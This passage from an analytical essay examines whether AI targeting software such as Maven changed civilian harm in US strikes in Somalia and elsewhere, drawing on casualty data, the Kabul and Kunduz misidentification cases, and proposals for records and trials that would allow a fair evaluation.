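| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Here both total civilian deaths and deaths per strike rose. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19.

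The higher rate is weak evidence because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike are equally weak evidence, because one more strike that killed eight people before December 2017 would have raised the earlier rate to 0.51 and almost erased the difference.

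Even a real rise may not have come from AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened its rules for strikes, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and civilian deaths without any software.

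Since the rules changed first, some of the "before" strikes probably took place under the looser rules. Researchers could split the records at both dates. If the rate had already risen before December 2017, that would suggest the looser rules were the cause, though there may be too few strikes between the two dates to tell.

It is also not known which strikes used the software. The number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, and Shabibi concludes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". That role may have been small, since analysts in Somalia reportedly soon stopped using the first models.

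One case from this period shows how little can be learned from the totals. In April 2018 a US drone strike killed a woman and her young daughter, whom the strike team mistook for an adult man, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2023). The misreading happened under the loosened rules and after Maven's arrival, but no public account establishes whether AI played any part in it.

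Shabibi correctly finds no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, but these data could hardly have provided it. If Maven had prevented 10 deaths while the new rules caused 50, the totals would still have risen. The increase in strikes fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. Looser rules and faster software could also have reinforced each other, as they reportedly did in Gaza.

### Who counts the dead

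The counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates from its better-supported reports that declared or likely US actions killed 91 to 167 civilians, whereas US forces had confirmed five deaths. The 104 deaths in the four years Shabibi compares already exceed Airwars' lower figure, so the comparison probably includes weaker reports or later additions.

Airwars could also be overcounting, because its broad criteria may lead it to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, according to an analysis on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online. The analysis examined 30 alleged incidents from 2023, 21 of which Airwars itself had recorded as contested. If the same problem affected the earlier years, it could have skewed the comparison in either direction.

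Recorded civilian deaths can rise while actual deaths fall if investigators start looking more carefully. Suppose strikes kill 100 civilians one year and investigators find 20 of them. The next year strikes kill 60, but investigators have better video and find 30. Recorded deaths rise by half while actual deaths fall by 40 percent. Recorded deaths can also fall while actual deaths rise if a force stops checking who died, as the Israeli military reportedly did after strikes on junior targets.

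Outsiders will find it harder to repeat the Somalia analysis for recent strikes. In *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, DeCamp (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, and that it announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026.

### How people misread targets without AI

Evaluations have to compare AI with the people it assists, who also make serious mistakes. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of the civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan, the US military had attacked civilians it mistook for the target. The military had at first assumed that civilians died mostly because they were near a real target. Precise weapons do not prevent deaths caused by mistaken identification.

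CNA has examined about 2,000 incidents over two decades of military operations. Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two kinds. In a misperception, civilians look or behave like a threat. In a misassociation, correct information about a real target is linked to the wrong person or place. For instance, a drone crew might lose a fighter's car in traffic and follow a similar one.

Before the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021, US forces watched an aid worker named Ahmadi for eight hours and mistook his errands for preparations for a car bombing. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", according to The Intercept (2021). More time might not have helped, because each stop seemed to fit what the team already believed.

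In a second error, nobody noticed in real time that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, CBS News reported. The missile killed seven children and three men. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said telling reporters that he had weeks to study the same data that the team had to judge within hours.

The military first announced that it had stopped a suicide bomber. The strike would have been recorded as a success if reporters had not investigated, so official data probably undercount misidentification. After a strike, bystanders are easier to recognise as civilians than people the force has already recorded as enemies.

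The attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz in October 2015 was a misassociation. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a building that the Taliban occupied. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, and a communications system failed on the way, which cut the crew off from several headquarters. The aircraft had also come under missile fire, and the crew attacked the hospital believing it was the Taliban building about 400 metres away. The Intercept (2016) reported that the investigation found nobody had fired from the hospital.

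US officials began receiving word at 2:19 am that the hospital was under attack, but the ground commander did not halt the strike until 19 minutes later, according to a summary by CENTCOM, the US command for the region. It was initially unclear who was firing, and messages passed through several levels of command. Sources give different death tolls even for this strike, one of the most closely investigated of that war. The figure is at least 30 in the CENTCOM summary and 42 in Doctors Without Borders (2016), as MSF is known in English.

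The Kabul and Kunduz strikes show that trained people with good sensors can misread a target badly. Comparing their error rate with AI's would require knowing what share of *all* strikes hit the wrong people. These two strikes can't be used to estimate that share, because they became known for being so bad. Neither can Lewis's finding that misidentification accounts for about half of the incidents, because it covers only strikes that harmed civilians.

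### Could AI prevent these mistakes?

The best argument for AI here is that it can keep looking for evidence that a focused crew ignores. Operators often zoom in just before firing and so lose sight of the surroundings. Software could watch the wider area the whole time and warn them when somebody walks into it. Lewis and Ilachinski propose such an alert and several others:

- a warning that new images differ from those behind the casualty estimate, for example because more cars are parked outside;
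- a warning that the vehicle on the screen may not be the one the crew was following earlier;
- recognition of protective symbols, such as a red cross on a roof.

In Kabul, the first kind of alert could have given the crew two minutes' notice of the child. Lewis and Ilachinski also identify a gap that software might fill, which is that the US military notes when someone visits a suspected enemy location but had no matching process for visits that suggest a person is harmless. Ahmadi's car reportedly stopped at a humanitarian organisation's office that day. A system that displayed that stop as prominently as the suspicious ones would have given the team a reason to doubt that he was a threat.

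It is less certain that the alerts would have helped at Kunduz. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that coloured symbols are hard to see through infrared sensors, and this also limits software that receives the same infrared image. An automatic check against the no-strike list would have identified the hospital more reliably, because it needs only coordinates.

Most of these alerts address harm to bystanders and mix-ups more directly than they address mistaken beliefs about what a building is used for. Suppose misidentification and harm to bystanders each account for 50 of 100 incidents. Software that eliminated all the bystander incidents would halve the total, but if it also let the force carry out twice as many strikes, the total would return to 100, all misidentifications. Better detection can also add a possible target, as it did at Barisha.

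Very little data supports the hope that these systems reduce civilian harm. Lewis and Ilachinski mention that field experiments by Australian forces showed that recognising protective symbols was useful, but they give no results. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that AI models could fill gaps in human cognition that lead to civilian harm, but its example is a training exercise in which analysts protected soldiers by using social media to detect an ambush. Palantir told Shabibi that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but that is a claim about its product rather than a measurement.

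Better figures exist for measures that did not need AI. In 2009, CNA analysts studied incidents in Afghanistan, and commanders changed their rules on air strikes and checkpoints in response. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year, and the rate per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. In January 2011 the analysts noticed that several rates were rising again, commanders made further changes, and the rates came back down. These before-and-after comparisons have the same weakness as the Somalia figures, and CNA was evaluating changes it had helped to design. Still, the changes were based on specific causes found in individual incidents.

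Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. Analysis of the Afghan data later showed that this increased harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers. An AI alert that seems just as sensible could also increase harm, for instance if crews stop looking for children because they expect the software to find them.

### What an assessment after the strike can reveal

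Battle damage assessment, which US doctrine divides into three stages, gives a force a routine chance to discover such failures. The warehouse example shows what the force could learn at each stage.

| Stage | Question | What analysts would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical damage | Did the weapon hit, and what did it destroy? | The roof has collapsed |
| 2. Functional damage | Can the target still do its job? | Nobody can store ammunition there |
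| 3. Effect on the wider system | Is the enemy weaker? | The enemy's guns fire as many shells as before |

Analysts can complete the first two stages without questioning the target folder's description. The third stage is the first to produce a result that does not fit it. Even then, analysts might conclude that the enemy has other stores, so they would need to recheck the original evidence to see whether this building was a store at all.

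After the strike on the school in Minab, analysts finished the first two stages within a week, and their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, more than four months after the strike, although sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike.

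A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time because the case needed people from outside the agencies involved. The concern is reasonable because the DIA runs the database that contained the wrong label. But one of Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead, with the DIA's review serving as evidence in the investigation.

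Cohen's sources also suggest a political motive. The year before, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth later fired the DIA's director. One source said senior leaders did not want a repeat. The sources are anonymous and the motive is unproven, but if they are right, the officials who decide whether to assess a strike had reason to avoid learning the result.

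The usual practice can miss misreadings even when it works. If only noteworthy strikes reliably get a full review, a strike on a misread warehouse will not get one, because nobody knows the warehouse was misread. A force would also need to fully review a random sample of ordinary strikes.

### The records a fair comparison needs

Lewis, who worked on the Afghan analyses, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, and not in whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without such checks, he said, nobody can tell if AI tools are making things better or worse. An armed force that wanted to know would have to record, for every nomination:

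- whether software proposed, ranked or summarised it, with the version and the score threshold;
- what evidence reviewers saw, what they added from elsewhere and how long they took;
- who approved or rejected it and why, including any warnings they overrode;
- the rules of engagement and the permitted civilian casualties at the time;
- the expected civilian harm and, after a strike, the harm that investigators found;
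- reports from residents, hospitals and monitoring groups, and how the force resolved disagreements with them.

Some of this already exists. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted that death toll, from two 2025 strikes in Yemen, in a report that Congress requires. Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) finds that the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from that year. A casualty list alone would not be enough, since it does not show which targets software recommended or which ones reviewers rejected.

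The force would also need a comparison group. It could introduce a new tool in some units months before others, under the same rules, and compare the two sets of units over the same period. For targets that can wait, it could randomly choose which nominations get an additional AI check, while all of them go through the normal human review. Investigators should follow up both groups equally thoroughly, preferably without knowing which is which.

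Such a comparison requires many strikes. If 20 percent of strikes harm civilians, detecting a fall to 15 percent would normally require about 900 strikes in each group. The Somalia comparison included only 217 in total. If only 2 percent of strikes harm civilians, detecting a fall to 1.5 percent would require almost 11,000 in each group, more than the first month of the Iran war could have provided.

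Checking nominations gives a force an answer sooner, because a nomination is more likely to be wrong than a strike is to kill civilians. The force can also estimate what would happen if no human approved strikes, without actually letting the software strike alone. Suppose reviewers reject 60 of 1,000 nominations. Investigators later establish that 35 of the 60 were civilian sites and 25 were real targets, and that 15 of the 940 approved nominations were wrong. Review stopped 35 of 50 wrong nominations, a catch rate of 70 percent, but also blocked 25 real targets. Planted errors can measure the catch rate faster, but only real rejections show what kinds of mistakes the software makes in this war. To learn from those rejections, investigators have to find out what was in buildings that the force decided not to bomb.
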